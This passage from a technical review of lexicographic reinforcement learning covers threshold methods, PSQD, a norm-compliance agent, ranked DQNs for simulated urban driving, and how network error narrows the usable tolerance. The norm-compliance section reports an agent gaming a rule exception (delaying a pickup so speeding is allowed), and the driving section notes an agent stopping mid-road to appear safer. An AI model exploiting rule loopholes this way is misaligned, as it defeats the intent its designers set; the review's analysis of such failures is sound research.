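Practitioners often use constant rates so that the agent can keep adapting. The experiments can still show that the algorithm works acceptably in these tasks, but they don't test the theorem, and good results would not mean that its conditions are unnecessary.

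### One network for many thresholds

Each tolerance in a sweep requires a new training run. Dornheim's gTLO avoids this by giving its network fixed thresholds as an input. The agent draws a new threshold for every training episode, so a single network learns to act for a range of requirements.

The network is a DQN with shared layers that process the state, followed by a separate branch, or head, for each objective. A head receives only the thresholds of the objectives ranked above its own, because only those determine which actions remain available.

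Dornheim tested gTLO in deep-sea treasure, a standard benchmark in which a submarine can collect one of ten treasures. More valuable treasures are farther away, and each step carries a penalty of 1. The nearest treasure is worth 1 and takes one step, another is worth 24 and takes 13 steps, and the largest is worth 124 and takes 19 steps. The agent received the grid only as an image.

The benchmark suits threshold methods because no weighted sum selects the treasure worth 24. If w is the weight on treasure, this treasure scores 24w − 13. It beats the nearest treasure, which scores w − 1, only if w is above 0.52, and it beats the largest, which scores 124w − 19, only if w is below 0.06. A threshold of 20 selects it because it is the closest treasure worth more than 20.

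After 250,000 steps, gTLO had found an average of 98% of the ten best trade-offs across ten runs. A similar network trained on weighted sums found only two of them, the nearest treasure and the largest. An earlier deep method, dTLQ, which trains a separate network for each threshold, found 66%.

To measure the benefit of sharing a network, Dornheim also trained gTLO's network separately for each of ten thresholds. The separate networks did about as well in the end but needed roughly 142,000 steps to find all ten trade-offs for the first time, compared with 61,000 for the shared network. Dornheim also gave the separate networks an advantage by choosing their thresholds with knowledge of where the treasures were.

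The second test was a simulation of deep drawing, in which a press forms a metal sheet into a cup. At five points in the process, the agent chooses one of seven forces for holding the sheet. Its goals are to produce walls of even thickness and to use little material. Friction varies at random between episodes. The separately trained networks performed better at first, but gTLO outperformed them after about 1,250 episodes. Its solutions also followed the requested thresholds in a more orderly way. Weighted sums again missed the compromises in the middle, even after 10,000 episodes.

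In both tasks, the reward with the threshold arrives only at the end of an episode, as threshold methods require. Dornheim's method therefore does not cover a car that can incur a safety penalty at any moment. A tolerance could also be an input to the network and would not have this limit, but repeated concessions would still cause losses.

### Continuous actions

LDQN and gTLO compute a value for every action and compare them. A robot arm whose motors accept any force within a range has infinitely many actions, so the agent cannot list those that pass a filter. Rietz, Schaffernicht and colleagues (2023), in *Prioritized Soft Q-Decomposition for Lexicographic Reinforcement Learning*, extend the tolerance filter to this case. (Policy-gradient methods, such as the one that Qiu, Wang and colleagues present in *LPPG-RL*, instead adjust the policy directly.)

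Their method, PSQD, turns the filter into a penalty. For each objective except the last, an indicator c_i(s, a) equals 1 if the action is within the tolerance and 0 if it is not. The combined value for n objectives is

Q(s, a) = ln c₁(s, a) + … + ln c_(n−1)(s, a) + Q_n(s, a)

Since ln 1 is 0 and ln 0 is treated as minus infinity, an action that passes every filter keeps its value for the last objective, and any other action has a value of minus infinity. With a safety tolerance of 0.05 in the three-action state, the combined values are 2 for A, 5 for B and minus infinity for C.

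PSQD builds on soft Q-learning, in which the agent picks actions with probabilities proportional to e^Q instead of always taking the best one. In this state, the agent would pick B about 95% of the time, A about 5% and C never. Soft Q-learning also rewards the agent for varying its choices. Rietz and colleagues use it because a less deterministic agent finds more near-optimal actions, which leaves more options for the lower-priority objectives.

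The bonus for variety also enters the values that the filter compares. A state with two actions of value 0 has a soft value of ln(e⁰ + e⁰), or 0.69, while a state with one action of value 0 and one with a very low value has a soft value of almost 0. Two actions that lead to these states can be equally safe, yet their soft values differ by about 0.62 at a discount factor of 0.9, so a tolerance of 0.05 would remove the second action. Keeping options open may be sensible, but it means that a tolerance for soft values does not measure safety alone. Scaling up the rewards makes the bonus relatively smaller.

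PSQD also differs from LDQN in training the objectives in sequence rather than all at once. It first learns the most important objective without restrictions, then learns each lower one using only the actions that the higher ones permit. This follows the order of the induction in the tabular convergence proof. Learning in sequence also lets a designer reuse a learned skill, such as avoiding obstacles, in several tasks. Rietz and colleagues combine such skills without further training and then adapt the result, using only stored data if necessary.

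As printed, their filter for each objective compares an action with the best of all actions, while LDQN compares it with the best of those that remain. With three objectives, the printed rule can eliminate every action. In the three-action state, a safety tolerance of 0.05 admits only A and B, but a speed tolerance of 1 admits only C, which has the highest speed, so no action passes both. LDQN prevents this by taking the maximum over the remaining actions.

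Rietz and colleagues say that their formula reduces a lexicographic problem to a single reward. This is compatible with Skalse and Abate's theorem that no single reward reproduces a lexicographic ranking of policies, because the reward in PSQD can be minus infinity and depends on Q-functions that the agent has already learned. The reward also does not rank all policies, since any two that take forbidden actions both have a value of minus infinity, even if one does so once a year and the other at every step.

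The convergence theorem for PSQD assumes finitely many admissible actions. For continuous actions, PSQD replaces the exact update with an approximate one that trains neural networks, and the theorem does not apply to this approximate update. In simulated robot-control tasks, PSQD preserved the order of priority during learning, while the baseline methods traded the objectives off against each other.

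### Ranking compliance with norms above reward

Alcaraz's 2026 thesis applies a lexicographic filter to norms of conduct. Its agent, π-NoCCHIO, learns one Q-function for norm violations and another for the task reward, and puts avoiding violations ahead of the task reward. The tests use Q-learning in small grid worlds, which separates the effect of the ranking from the complications of a large perception task.

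The violation signal comes from the judge, a component that contains a model of each stakeholder, such as a taxi company or the police. The models contribute arguments for and against applying a norm in the current situation. For example, a ban on stopping in the road may have an exception for taxis, which a free parking space nearby may cancel. If the norm still applies and the agent has broken it, the agent receives −1 for that norm. The stakeholder models are needed only for training, because the trained Q-functions contain what the agent has learned from them.

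*What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent* tests the agent as a taxi on a 10 × 10 grid with norms against driving on the pavement, speeding and stopping in the road. After two million steps, the agent earned 77 points in the basic version, where the maximum without a violation was 79. Alcaraz attributes the two-point gap to the agent's coarse representation of time.

In a version with a shortcut across the pavement, an agent with strict ranking avoided the pavement. An agent with a tolerance of 1 took the shortcut and earned more reward, but committed one violation. The tolerance applies separately at each step, so an episode of 60 steps could contain up to 60 violations, although Alcaraz describes the setting as tolerating one. To enforce a limit of one violation per episode, the state would have to include the number of earlier violations.

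In another version of the task, the taxi had no time penalty while it was empty. The norm against speeding has an exception for a taxi carrying a passenger in the evening, when the taxi counts as late. The agent learned to wait until evening to pick up the passenger and then drive fast, which earned the highest possible reward of 140.5 with no violations. Alcaraz calls this norm avoidance. A smaller tolerance would not prevent it, because the agent's estimates were accurate and it followed the ranking exactly. The fault was in the violation signal, which gave the same value to obeying the speed limit and to arranging an exception from it.

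## Urban driving with safety ranked first

Most people would rank avoiding a crash above obeying a traffic rule, and both above a smooth ride. A weighted sum of rewards can reverse that order. *A Review of Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning* (Abouelazm, Michel and Zöllner, 2024) describes a car blocked by an obstacle, which may crash rather than wait because the penalties for making no progress add up to more than the penalty for a collision. If the penalty for standing still is 0.05 per step and the discount factor is 0.99, the total penalty for waiting forever is 5. Any collision penalty below 5 then makes an immediate crash the better choice, whereas an agent that ranks safety first does not weigh collisions against delay.

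Li and Czarnecki developed their ranked DQN for driving and tested it in 2018 in SUMO, a traffic simulator. Their collision rates are now out of date, since later systems drive from camera images in more realistic simulators, but few researchers since then have described their design choices so fully.

### The intersection and its four objectives

In the simulation, a major road crosses a minor road, and traffic is random. The car gets a random route in each episode and has to turn from the correct lane. Traffic on the minor road has to yield. SUMO's rule-based driver model controls the other vehicles. The car has nine actions: three strengths of braking, three of acceleration, keeping its speed, and changing lane to the left or right. The simulation treats each vehicle as a moving point and lane changes as instantaneous.

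The simulator gives the agent the position, relative speed, heading and signals of up to 32 surrounding vehicles, so the agent does not have to interpret images. The simulator also indicates which vehicles have right of way and labels each vehicle's relation to the car, such as "ahead", "merging" or "crossing". These labels do not depend on the exact shape of the road, so the learned policy may work on other roads.

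| Rank | Objective | Type | Reward or rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Valid lane changes | Hand-written | Removes changes into a lane that does not exist and changes inside the intersection |
| 2 | Safety | Learned | −1 for a collision, or if the time to collision with any vehicle is below 3 seconds and falling |
| 3 | Traffic rules | Learned | −1 for failing to yield, −0.02 for failing to proceed with right of way, up to −1 for being in the wrong lane |
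| 4 | Comfort and speed | Hand-written | Prefers acceleration up to the speed limit, but avoids extreme actions and lane changes |

Time to collision is how long two vehicles would take to hit each other if they kept their current speed and direction. Including it gives the agent a warning before a crash. The 2024 review recommends combining a collision penalty with a continuous measure of risk, and describes time to collision as a better measure than distance.

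Giving near misses and collisions the same penalty can make crashing score better than avoiding a crash. Suppose hard braking avoids a crash, but the time to collision keeps falling for three more steps. With a discount factor of 0.9, the total penalty is 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 = 2.71. If the car does not brake, it has one such step and then crashes, which ends the episode with a total penalty of 1 + 0.9 = 1.9. Ranking cannot prevent this, because both events belong to the same objective. The trained agent may not have had this problem, as Li and Czarnecki call their description simplified and say their code sets the reward to 0 where the time-to-collision estimate is unsuitable.

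Each learned objective has its own network, which takes only the inputs it needs. The traffic-rule network receives little more than the right of way and the car's speed, lane and distance to the intersection. The safety network does not receive the right of way. The traffic-rule objective also has its own episodes, which end whenever the right of way or the road changes. A single-reward agent cannot end an episode for one part of its reward and continue it for another.

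### What a tolerance of 0.2 allows

Li and Czarnecki used a tolerance of 0.2 for both learned objectives during training. Before testing, they adjusted the safety tolerance by hand on the training scenarios, but they do not report the final value.

A tolerance of 0.2 is permissive for safety. If the safest action carries no risk, an action with a 15% chance of an immediate collision passes the filter. An action that makes a single near miss unavoidable 16 steps later also passes if the discount factor is 0.9, because 0.9¹⁶ is about 0.185.

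The same tolerance has a different effect on traffic rules. The penalty for failing to proceed for one step is only 0.02, a tenth of the tolerance, so waiting usually passes the filter even when the car has right of way. The hand-written rule for comfort and speed then gets the car moving, because it favors acceleration. Without a last objective like this, the car could keep waiting, like the agent in the corridor that never reached its goal.

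Tightening the safety tolerance after training also means that the agent chooses actions with a different tolerance from the one used to update its values. The traffic-rule values therefore still depend on actions that the filter now removes. The safety values do not change, because only the lane-change rule ranks above safety.

Over a whole trip, losses of 0.2 per action can add up to 2 at a discount factor of 0.9 and 20 at 0.99. Li proposes a planning algorithm that instead limits the total loss and tracks how much is still allowed. Suppose the limit is 0.2, the discount factor is 0.9 and the first action loses 0.05. That leaves 0.15, so the next action can lose up to 0.15/0.9, or about 0.167, because its loss is discounted by one step. The car can therefore use most of the allowed loss on one useful action, but little is then left for later actions. Li proves that this algorithm finds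 exactly the policies that keep the total loss within the limit, but it needs the transition probabilities.

### One safety value per surrounding vehicle

With 32 vehicles in the scene, a penalty of −1 does not indicate which of them the car nearly hit. The ordinary safety network passes each vehicle's data through the same layers and adds up the results, so their order makes no difference. It still has to learn from many episodes which vehicles matter in which situations.

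Li and Czarnecki's factored Q-function splits the problem by vehicle. For each surrounding vehicle i, the network learns a separate value Q_i, which depends only on the car's own state s₀, the state s_i of that vehicle, and the action. Its reward is −1 only for a collision or near miss with vehicle i. The safety value of an action is the lowest of these values:

Q(s, a) = min_i Q_i(s₀, s_i, a)

If braking has a value of −0.05 with respect to the car ahead and −0.40 with respect to the truck behind, its overall value is the lower of the two, −0.40. The network uses the same weights for every vehicle, so what is learned from one car ahead applies to every car ahead. A single scene can provide up to 32 such training examples.

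Taking the minimum tends to make actions look safer than they are. Suppose an action has an independent 10% chance of an immediate collision with each of three vehicles. The minimum is −0.10, but the chance of a collision is 1 − 0.9³, or about 27%. An action with a 10% chance of hitting just one of the vehicles, and no chance of hitting the others, also gets −0.10, so the filter treats both actions the same at any tolerance.

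Evaluating each vehicle separately can also miss a danger. Suppose the car moves into a short gap where it can avoid the vehicle ahead only by braking and the vehicle behind only by accelerating. The value for the vehicle ahead is calculated as if the car will brake, and the value for the vehicle behind as if it will accelerate. Both values are 0, and so is their minimum, even though the car cannot brake and accelerate at once. Li and Czarnecki originally describe the per-vehicle values as extra inputs to an ordinary safety network, which could in principle learn to correct such errors, but in the experiment they used only the minimum.

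### Results at the intersection and on a ring road

Li and Czarnecki compared three agents: a single-reward DQN trained on a weighted sum, the ranked DQN, and the ranked DQN with the factored Q-function. All three used double DQN and a replay buffer that sampled transitions with large errors more often. They tested each agent in 1,000 random episodes, then tested the factored agent on a ring road that was absent from its training.

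| Agent | Collisions | Yielding violations | Turning violations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single-reward DQN | 32.9% | 8.5% | 16.4% |
| Ranked DQN | 10.9% | 0.9% | 7.6% |
| Ranked DQN, factored | 3.6% | 1.0% | 2.4% |
| Ranked DQN, factored, on the ring road | 3.5% | 0.4% | not applicable |

The differences in collision rate between the three agents are too large to come from the choice of test episodes. With 1,000 episodes, the 95% margin of error is about 2 percentage points for the ranked DQN and about 1 for the factored version. But Li and Czarnecki report only one trained agent of each kind, so the table does not show how much the results would vary between training runs.

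The factored agent reached a good policy within 500,000 training steps, compared with 3 million for the ordinary ranked agent. Each step took almost twice as long, because the network had up to 32 additional targets to compute, so the saving in computing time was closer to threefold than sixfold. (The paper gives the times as 26 and 14 minutes per step. At 14 minutes each, 3 million steps would take about 80 years, so these figures must refer to larger units of training.)

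The ring-road result suggests the description of the traffic worked as intended. Traffic already on the ring has right of way, and the agent yielded to it without further training. The test does not cover a new simulator or different drivers, since SUMO controlled the traffic on both roads.

Collision rates can mislead when read alone. During training, the single-reward agent briefly seemed to become safer than the ranked ones, but videos showed that it had learned to stop abruptly in the middle of the road and wait until the traffic cleared. Frequent collisions can also lower the number of turning violations, because a car that crashes early never gets the chance to turn from the wrong lane.

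Even the best agent crashed about once in 28 episodes, which is far too often for a real car.

### What the comparison isolates

The drop from 32.9% to 10.9% may not be due to the ranking, because the two agents also differ in other ways. The ranked agent has separate networks for safety and traffic rules, each with a smaller set of inputs. One hand-written rule removes impossible lane changes and another makes the final choice, so the ranked agent has less to learn. It can also explore one objective at a time, and its designers tuned the safety tolerance before the test.

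Li and Czarnecki tried several sets of weights for the single reward without finding a significantly better one, and acknowledge that a good set may exist. This supports their practical point that good weights are hard to find, especially since each new set requires retraining the agent, but it does not show that a well-chosen weighted sum would have done worse.

A more informative control would keep both learned networks and both rules but choose among the valid actions by a weighted sum of the two Q-values. If the ranked agent still had fewer collisions than this control, the difference would be due to the filters.

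The two ranked agents are much easier to compare because they differ mainly in the structure of the safety network. The drop from 10.9% to 3.6% probably comes from learning about vehicles separately. That method doesn't depend on ranking, so a single-reward agent could have used it for the safety part of its reward. Turning violations also fell, from 7.6% to 2.4%, although the traffic-rule network had the same structure in both agents. A more accurate safety filter may have left that network better actions to choose from.

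### Pedestrians, actor-critic methods and continuous control

In *Navigation in Urban Environments Amongst Pedestrians*, Deshpande, Vaufreydaz and Spalanzani (2021) applied the method to a car driving among pedestrians. They built their own environment in CARLA, a three-dimensional driving simulator, and trained one network for safety and one for speed. To filter the car's four possible actions, the agent multiplied the best action's value by a factor instead of subtracting a tolerance from it, so the rule's effect depended on the sign of the values. They do not report the factor.

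Over 100 episodes, the ranked agent performed better than a single-objective DQN on both a known map and an unknown one. With that many episodes, a difference of a few percentage points in collisions would mean little, since a collision rate of 5%, for example, would have a margin of error of about 4 points. The ranked agent also used two networks instead of one, so, as in SUMO, it is unclear how much of the improvement comes from the ranking.

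*Lexicographic Actor-Critic Deep Reinforcement Learning for Urban Autonomous Driving*, by Zhang, Lin, Han and Lv (2023), extended ranked objectives to actor-critic methods. In these methods, one network, the actor, gives each action a probability, and another, the critic, estimates values that are used to improve the actor. According to Qiu and colleagues, this method still filters actions by checking every candidate for each objective, as Li and Czarnecki's does. It therefore needs a finite list of actions.

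Qiu and colleagues' method avoids the list by filtering changes to the policy instead of filtering actions. It computes how to change the policy's parameters to improve each objective. If a change that helps a lower-ranked objective would harm a higher-ranked one, the method removes the harmful part. Suppose a policy has two parameters, safety improves in the direction (1, 0) and speed improves in the direction (−1, 1). Following the speed direction would reduce safety, so the method moves in the direction (0, 1), which improves speed and leaves safety unchanged to a first approximation.

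The motivating example is a lane change in which avoiding collisions ranks above keeping to the lane, and keeping to the lane above speed. The tests, however, use a point that moves around an obstacle towards a goal. In the version with one goal, the other ranked methods tested earned more reward than this method for reaching the goal but failed to avoid the obstacle. This result makes the method a candidate for driving with continuous controls, but does not yet show how it would perform in traffic.

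### Five ranked objectives from camera and laser data

The 2026 driving version of *Beyond Scalar Rewards*, by Abouelazm, Michel and colleagues, uses a much harder test than the SUMO intersection. Their car has to cross CARLA intersections without traffic lights, using a front camera and a laser scanner. A single network takes these inputs and has a separate output, or head, for each of five objectives, in order of priority: safety, risk, lane keeping, progress and comfort. The agent chooses a target speed and a sideways position, and a conventional planner turns them into a path.

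The safety objective covers collisions and leaving the road, while the risk objective covers near misses and clearance. Separating these objectives prevents a crash from scoring better than a long near miss, as long as the difference in safety value exceeds the tolerance.

The agent, Pr-IQN, builds on implicit quantile networks (IQN), which estimate the distribution of returns instead of only its average. For example, the 10% quantile is the level that the return falls below in one case out of ten. To compare actions on one objective, Pr-IQN first puts the quantile estimates on a common scale. It then constructs an ideal profile Z*, which takes the best value of any action at each of K quantiles, and scores an action by its average distance from this profile:

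score(a) = −(1/K) · Σ_k | Z_k(a) − Z*_k |

An action drops out if another remaining action's score is higher by more than the tolerance.

Abouelazm, Michel and colleagues present this as a way to compare whole distributions without reducing them to a single statistic. As printed, however, the formula compares only averages. The ideal value Z*_k is never below Z_k(a), so the absolute difference is always Z*_k − Z_k(a). When one subtracts the scores of two actions, the ideal profile cancels out:

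score(a) − score(a′) = (1/K) · Σ_k Z_k(a) − (1/K) · Σ_k Z_k(a′)

Suppose one action has safety quantiles of −1 and 0, and another has −0.5 and −0.5. Both are 0.25 from the ideal profile on average, so they tie, even though the first can turn out worse. With a strict ranking of the objectives, Pr-IQN therefore keeps the same actions as the ordinary tolerance filter would with rescaled average values. The experiment is still valuable because it tests something very close to a lexicographic DQN on realistic inputs.

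The team trained every agent with three random seeds and tested it on three intersections not used in training. Traffic density is the number of other road users as a share of the maximum. "Restricted" means the training targets use the restricted maximum, and "unrestricted" means only the choice of action follows the ranking.

| Agent | Collisions, density 0.5 | Collisions, density 0.75 | Collisions, density 1.0 | Success, density 1.0 |
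|---|---|---|---|---|
| IQN, weighted sum | 24.8% | 47.2% | 53.8% | 43.4% |
| Ensemble of IQNs, weighted sum | 27.2% | 45.1% | 48.5% | 49.8% |
| Separate heads, averaged | 40.3% | 61.7% | 60.4% | 39.1% |
| Pr-IQN, tolerance 0.4, restricted | 21.7% | 40.3% | 51.2% | 45.5% |
| Pr-IQN, tolerance 0.2, restricted | 17.5% | 31.4% | 35.3% | 63.7% |
| Pr-IQN, tolerance 0.2, unrestricted | 13.6% | 27.7% | 33.5% | 61.2% |

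The third agent is close to the control missing in SUMO. It has one head per objective but no ranking, and it had the most collisions in the table at every density. Separate value estimates are therefore not enough to explain Pr-IQN's advantage. But this agent takes a plain average of the five heads, so safety has no more weight than comfort. A weighted average would have been a fairer comparison.

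In the densest traffic, Pr-IQN with a tolerance of 0.4 had slightly more collisions than the ensemble, while a tolerance of 0.2 cut them by about a third. The team tested no smaller value, so the results do not show how small the tolerance can be before noise in the safety estimates determines which action is chosen. This 0.2 also means something different from Li and Czarnecki's 0.2, because Pr-IQN measures values in standard deviations. If it computes the standard deviation separately in each state, a single very dangerous action widens the margin for all the others, much as it would with a tolerance based on the range between the best and worst actions.

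At a tolerance of 0.2, the agent using the restricted maximum collided slightly more often than the unrestricted agent at every density, though the differences are small given that there were only three seeds. It left the road less often and completed more crossings in the two denser settings. This is roughly what the tabular theory suggests, since the restriction changes only the lower objectives' targets. However, in a variant that does not rank risk and lane keeping against each other, the restriction lowered collisions from 45.3% to 34.3% in the densest traffic, although the unrestricted agent's results varied widely.

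It is not entirely clear whether the earlier driving agents used the restriction. Li and Czarnecki define their update with the restricted maximum, but the loss function in Li's thesis uses the ordinary maximum. Abouelazm, Michel and colleagues say that Li and Czarnecki's agent and Deshpande and colleagues' agent both take the maximum over all actions. Checking Li and Czarnecki's published code would settle the question for their agent.

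Pr-IQN's collision rate in dense traffic is 35.3%, about ten times the factored agent's rate in SUMO. The SUMO agent received exact positions and right of way from the simulator, while Pr-IQN had to infer the traffic situation from its sensors, so the gap does not show that Pr-IQN is the worse driver. Still, a collision rate of 35.3% means that ranking safety first has not come close to making a learned driver safe.

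### Collisions during training

All these agents learn safety by taking unsafe actions during training. When Li and Czarnecki's agent explores the safety objective, it picks at random from all actions that the lane-change rule allows, which can include full acceleration towards a stationary car. Deshpande and colleagues never let the rate of safety exploration fall below 30% during training. The tabular convergence theorem even requires the agent to keep trying every action, including those that cause a crash.

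Ranking safety first therefore describes the policy the designer hopes to have after training. In a simulator, collisions during training waste only computing time. Continuing to train on a real road requires some other protection against them.

An agent can learn from recorded data, so that it causes no new collisions while it trains. *LexiSafe* (2026) combines this approach with ranked objectives and gives driving as an example of a task with several levels of safety. It trains in K phases. The first K − 1 each minimise one safety cost, in order of importance, and the last maximises the reward. In its theory, the total amount of data required is the sum of the amounts required for each phase. However, careful drivers rarely crash, so recordings of their driving contain few dangerous actions. The networks must estimate the value of these actions from very little data, and errors may appear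 only when the car drives.

A hand-written safety rule could also rank above everything the agent learns, as the lane-change rule does in Li and Czarnecki's design. The 2024 review points to Responsibility-Sensitive Safety, a mathematical model that calculates the worst-case time to collision for a manoeuvre and can act as a layer on top of a car's planner. The review reports no known use of the model in a reinforcement-learning driver. As a first filter, the model would apply from the first training step, before the safety network has learned anything, but it would protect the car only as far as its assumptions about other road users hold.

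## How approximation error narrows the choice of tolerance

When Q-values are stored in a table, estimation errors fade with enough experience, so any tolerance between zero and the action gap eventually filters actions correctly. A neural network's errors may never fade, in which case the tolerance must be large enough to cover them but small enough to remove actions that are truly worse, and in some tasks no tolerance meets both conditions.

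### Where the tabular proof stops applying

The lemma behind the tabular proof assumes that each update changes one entry of the table and leaves the others alone. A network breaks this condition at once, because all its estimates depend on the same weights. *Improving Deep Reinforcement Learning by Reducing the Chain Effect* (2024) uses the word "churn" for changes in estimates outside the training batch, and traces them to the error on the trained example and to how closely the network links the two estimates. For a small training step with learning rate α,

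change in Q(s̄, ā) ≈ α · k · δ

Here (s̄, ā) is the untrained state-action pair, δ is the target minus the current estimate for the trained pair, and k (the kernel) measures how much the two estimates depend on the same weights. In a table, k is 1 for the trained entry and 0 for every other entry.

Because of this link, an update can make the errors grow. For example, suppose a formula with a single weight w values one state at w and the next at 2w. There are no rewards, so both true values are zero. With a discount factor of 0.9, the target for the first state is 0.9 × 2w = 1.8w, which is closer to zero than the worst estimate, 2w, as the lemma requires. But moving the first estimate towards 1.8w increases w, which also raises the second estimate and the next target. If the second state ends the episode, training on that final step pulls w back towards zero. With plain gradient steps, w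 still grows without limit if the agent trains on the first step more than five times as often as on the second. A table would store the two values separately, and both errors would shrink.

The induction over objectives also needs the higher-ranked estimates to settle, so that the filter eventually stops changing. Deep Q-learning agents show little sign of settling. *The Phenomenon of Policy Churn* (Schaul, Barreto and colleagues, 2022) reports that in a typical DQN run on Atari games, a single gradient update changed the highest-valued action in about 10% of all states. The median guess among more than 50 practitioners surveyed beforehand was that a change this large would take 1,000 updates. Late in training, when scores had stopped improving, each update still changed the highest-valued action in about 5% of states.

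Schaul and colleagues looked for the cause of the churn by removing one possible cause at a time. Churn stayed high when they fixed the training data and when they replaced the bootstrapped targets with observed returns. It dropped sharply only when they replaced the deep network with a linear function. They attribute the churn to noisy updates combined with a network in which every update can affect every state.

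For an agent with one reward, much of this is harmless, because the actions that swap places usually have almost the same value. The swaps can do more harm to an agent with ranked rewards, because two actions with almost the same safety can differ widely in speed. But the 10% figure doesn't carry over directly to that agent, because it measures changes in the top action, while a tolerance filter's output changes only when an action crosses the cut-off. If the tolerance is larger than the fluctuations, tied actions can swap places and still pass the filter.

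### The window for the tolerance

How large the tolerance must be follows from the definition of the filter. Let e be the largest error in a state's estimates for one objective, and g the true gap between the best admissible action and the next one that does not tie with it. Two tied actions can appear up to 2e apart, if the network overrates one by e and underrates the other by e. In the same way, the worse action can appear only g − 2e below the best. The filter is certain to be right only if

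2e ≤ τ < g − 2e

Such a tolerance exists only if g is greater than 4e. This condition is a derivation, not a published theorem. It must hold in every state where a mistake would matter, so a single tolerance for the whole task must work for both the largest error and the smallest gap among those states.

In the three-action state, the safety gap between the two safest actions and C is 0.20.

| Largest error e | Lowest reliable tolerance | Tolerance must stay below |
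|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.18 |
| 0.02 | 0.04 | 0.16 |
| 0.04 | 0.08 | 0.12 |
| 0.05 | none | none |

Safety estimates of −0.08 for A, −0.12 for B and −0.30 for C are all within 0.02 of the true values. With a tolerance of 0.03, the cut-off is −0.11, so the filter drops B. The agent then takes A, which is three units slower than B and no safer. A tolerance of 0.17 is too large. If the estimates are −0.12 for A, −0.12 for B and −0.28 for C, the cut-off is −0.29, so C passes and the agent takes it because it is the fastest.

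The midpoint of the window is always half the gap, which is 0.10 here. This is the best tolerance for a designer who knows the gap but not the error, though designers rarely know either.

The condition is too strict when the errors in a state have a common part, because that part does not affect the filter. The tolerance only has to be at least d and below g − d, where d is the width of the range that the errors span and is at most 2e.

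The condition also guards against the worst case, which may be rare. If the errors are independent and normally distributed with a standard deviation of 0.02, a tolerance of 0.04 keeps both A and B about 84% of the time, and a tolerance of 0.10 keeps both more than 99.9% of the time. But a network's errors often persist from one visit to a state to the next. If the network has learned a wrong value for a state, the filter can repeat the same mistake at every visit until further training happens to correct it.

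### How the filter magnifies errors

Within one objective, an error shrinks by the discount factor each time it passes to an earlier state, but no such factor applies between objectives. When a safety estimate crosses the cut-off, the speed target changes by the full difference in speed between the best action allowed before and the best action allowed after, even if the safety estimate barely moved. In the earlier LDQN example, a change of 0.002 in one safety estimate nearly doubled the speed target.

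One bad filter can therefore leave the next objective with no reliable tolerance, even if that objective's own network fits its targets perfectly. In the earlier three-action example, letting C through added an error of 3.6 to the preceding state's speed target. If the speed gap there is 3, a third objective gets a reliable filter only while speed errors stay below 0.75. The network roughly averages its targets, so the error is about 3.6 times the share of updates in which C passes. If that share exceeds about 21%, the filter is no longer guaranteed to be reliable.

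Vamplew, Watkins and colleagues (2024) measured a related effect, value function interference, in *Issues with Value-Based Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning*. In one of their tasks, the best first move leads to a state with two equally good choices, whose values on three objectives are (7, −1, −5) and (7, −5, −1). The agent's score is twice the first value minus the product of the other two, so both choices score 9. If the agent alternates between them, its estimate for the first move tends towards their average, (7, −3, −3), which scores only 5. The agent can then settle on a rival move that scores 7.

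The agents were tabular, and each trial ran for 500 episodes. With random tie-breaking, the agent ended with the inferior move in most trials over a wide range of settings. Always breaking ties in favour of the lower-numbered action reduced the share of such trials by almost 30 percentage points. The remaining failures probably occur because the best action changes during learning, and Vamplew and colleagues expect more of them in deep agents because of policy churn.

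Their scoring rule differs from a strict ranking, under which two actions that tie overall have equal values on every objective, so averaging them does no damage. For an agent that ranks its objectives, averaging can still do damage when the filter keeps changing, as in the earlier example where a zero tolerance kept A half the time and B the other half.

### Why safety gaps are often small

A designer can reduce e with more training or a better network, but the task determines g. For a safety objective with a reward of −1 for a collision, g is often far below 1.

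Discounting is one reason the gap can be small. If an action makes a collision unavoidable t steps later, and a safe alternative exists, the gap is γ^t. With an error of 0.02, the gap has to exceed 0.08. At a discount factor of 0.9, it does so for collisions up to 23 steps away.

A higher discount factor gives distant harm more weight, but it also lets more error build up. If every target is off by 0.002, the errors can accumulate to 0.002/(1 − γ), which is 0.02 at a discount factor of 0.9 and 0.2 at 0.99. In the second case the gap has to exceed 0.8 and the horizon is 22 steps, so in this worst case the higher discount factor doesn't extend the horizon.

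Harm that the agent can still avoid later creates no gap between the safety values of its actions. As a car approaches a stationary vehicle, accelerating and braking both have a safety value of 0 until the last moment at which braking would still work, because each Q-value assumes perfect driving afterwards. The filter is right to keep both actions until then, but safety depends entirely on the few states where the values differ, and a car that usually brakes early will have little data from those states.

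Random outcomes can produce small, nonzero gaps. The car that follows another too closely, with a 1% chance of a collision per step, has a gap of 0.01, so its safety errors must stay below 0.0025. If each step lasts a second and the designer switches to ten decisions per second, the risk per decision falls to about 0.1% and the permitted error falls to 0.00025, even though the risk of driving that way for a minute is the same.

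*Increasing the Action Gap* (Bellemare, Ostrovski and colleagues, 2015) gives a similar example with a single reward. An agent can abstain or eat cake, which is pleasant but has a one-in-two chance of leading to a permanently bad state. Eating once and abstaining ever after lowers the expected return by a tiny amount ε compared with always abstaining. An error of about ε in the estimated values can make the agent eat at every opportunity, which lowers the expected return by ε/(1 − γ/2). The paper also discusses tasks with very short time steps, in which each action contributes little to the result, such as a simulated bicycle ride of 50,000 or more steps.

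### Measured gaps and measured noise

Measurements from single-reward agents suggest that the gap can be very small relative to the error. In *Dueling Network Architectures for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2015), an agent trained with Double DQN on the Atari game Seaquest had an average gap of about 0.04 between its best and second-best actions, while the average value of a state was about 15. By the condition above, a gap of 0.04 requires errors below 0.01, or less than 0.1% of the value. Seaquest is an extreme comparison for a collision objective because its values are much larger than 1. The measured gap also comes from the network's own estimates, and some near ties may be true ties.

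*An Empirical Investigation of Value-Based Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning for Stochastic Environments* (Ding, Vamplew and colleagues, 2024) provides the clearest measurements of noise for agents with ranked objectives. In the test problem, a spaceship has to travel to another planet and back. On each leg it can take an indirect route that always succeeds, a faster direct route that succeeds 90% of the time, or a teleporter that takes no time and succeeds 85% of the time. The first objective is an overall success rate of at least 88%, and the second is to save time. The agents stored their value estimates in tables and trained for 20,000 episodes, with 20 runs per setting.

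| Rewards | Learning rate | Final policies in 20 runs | Runs that found the best policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Constant | 4 different ones | 1 |
| Original | Falls to zero | 1, the same every time | 0 |
| Extra penalty for failing | Constant | 6 different ones | 10 |
| Extra penalty for failing | Falls to zero | 1, the same every time | 20 |

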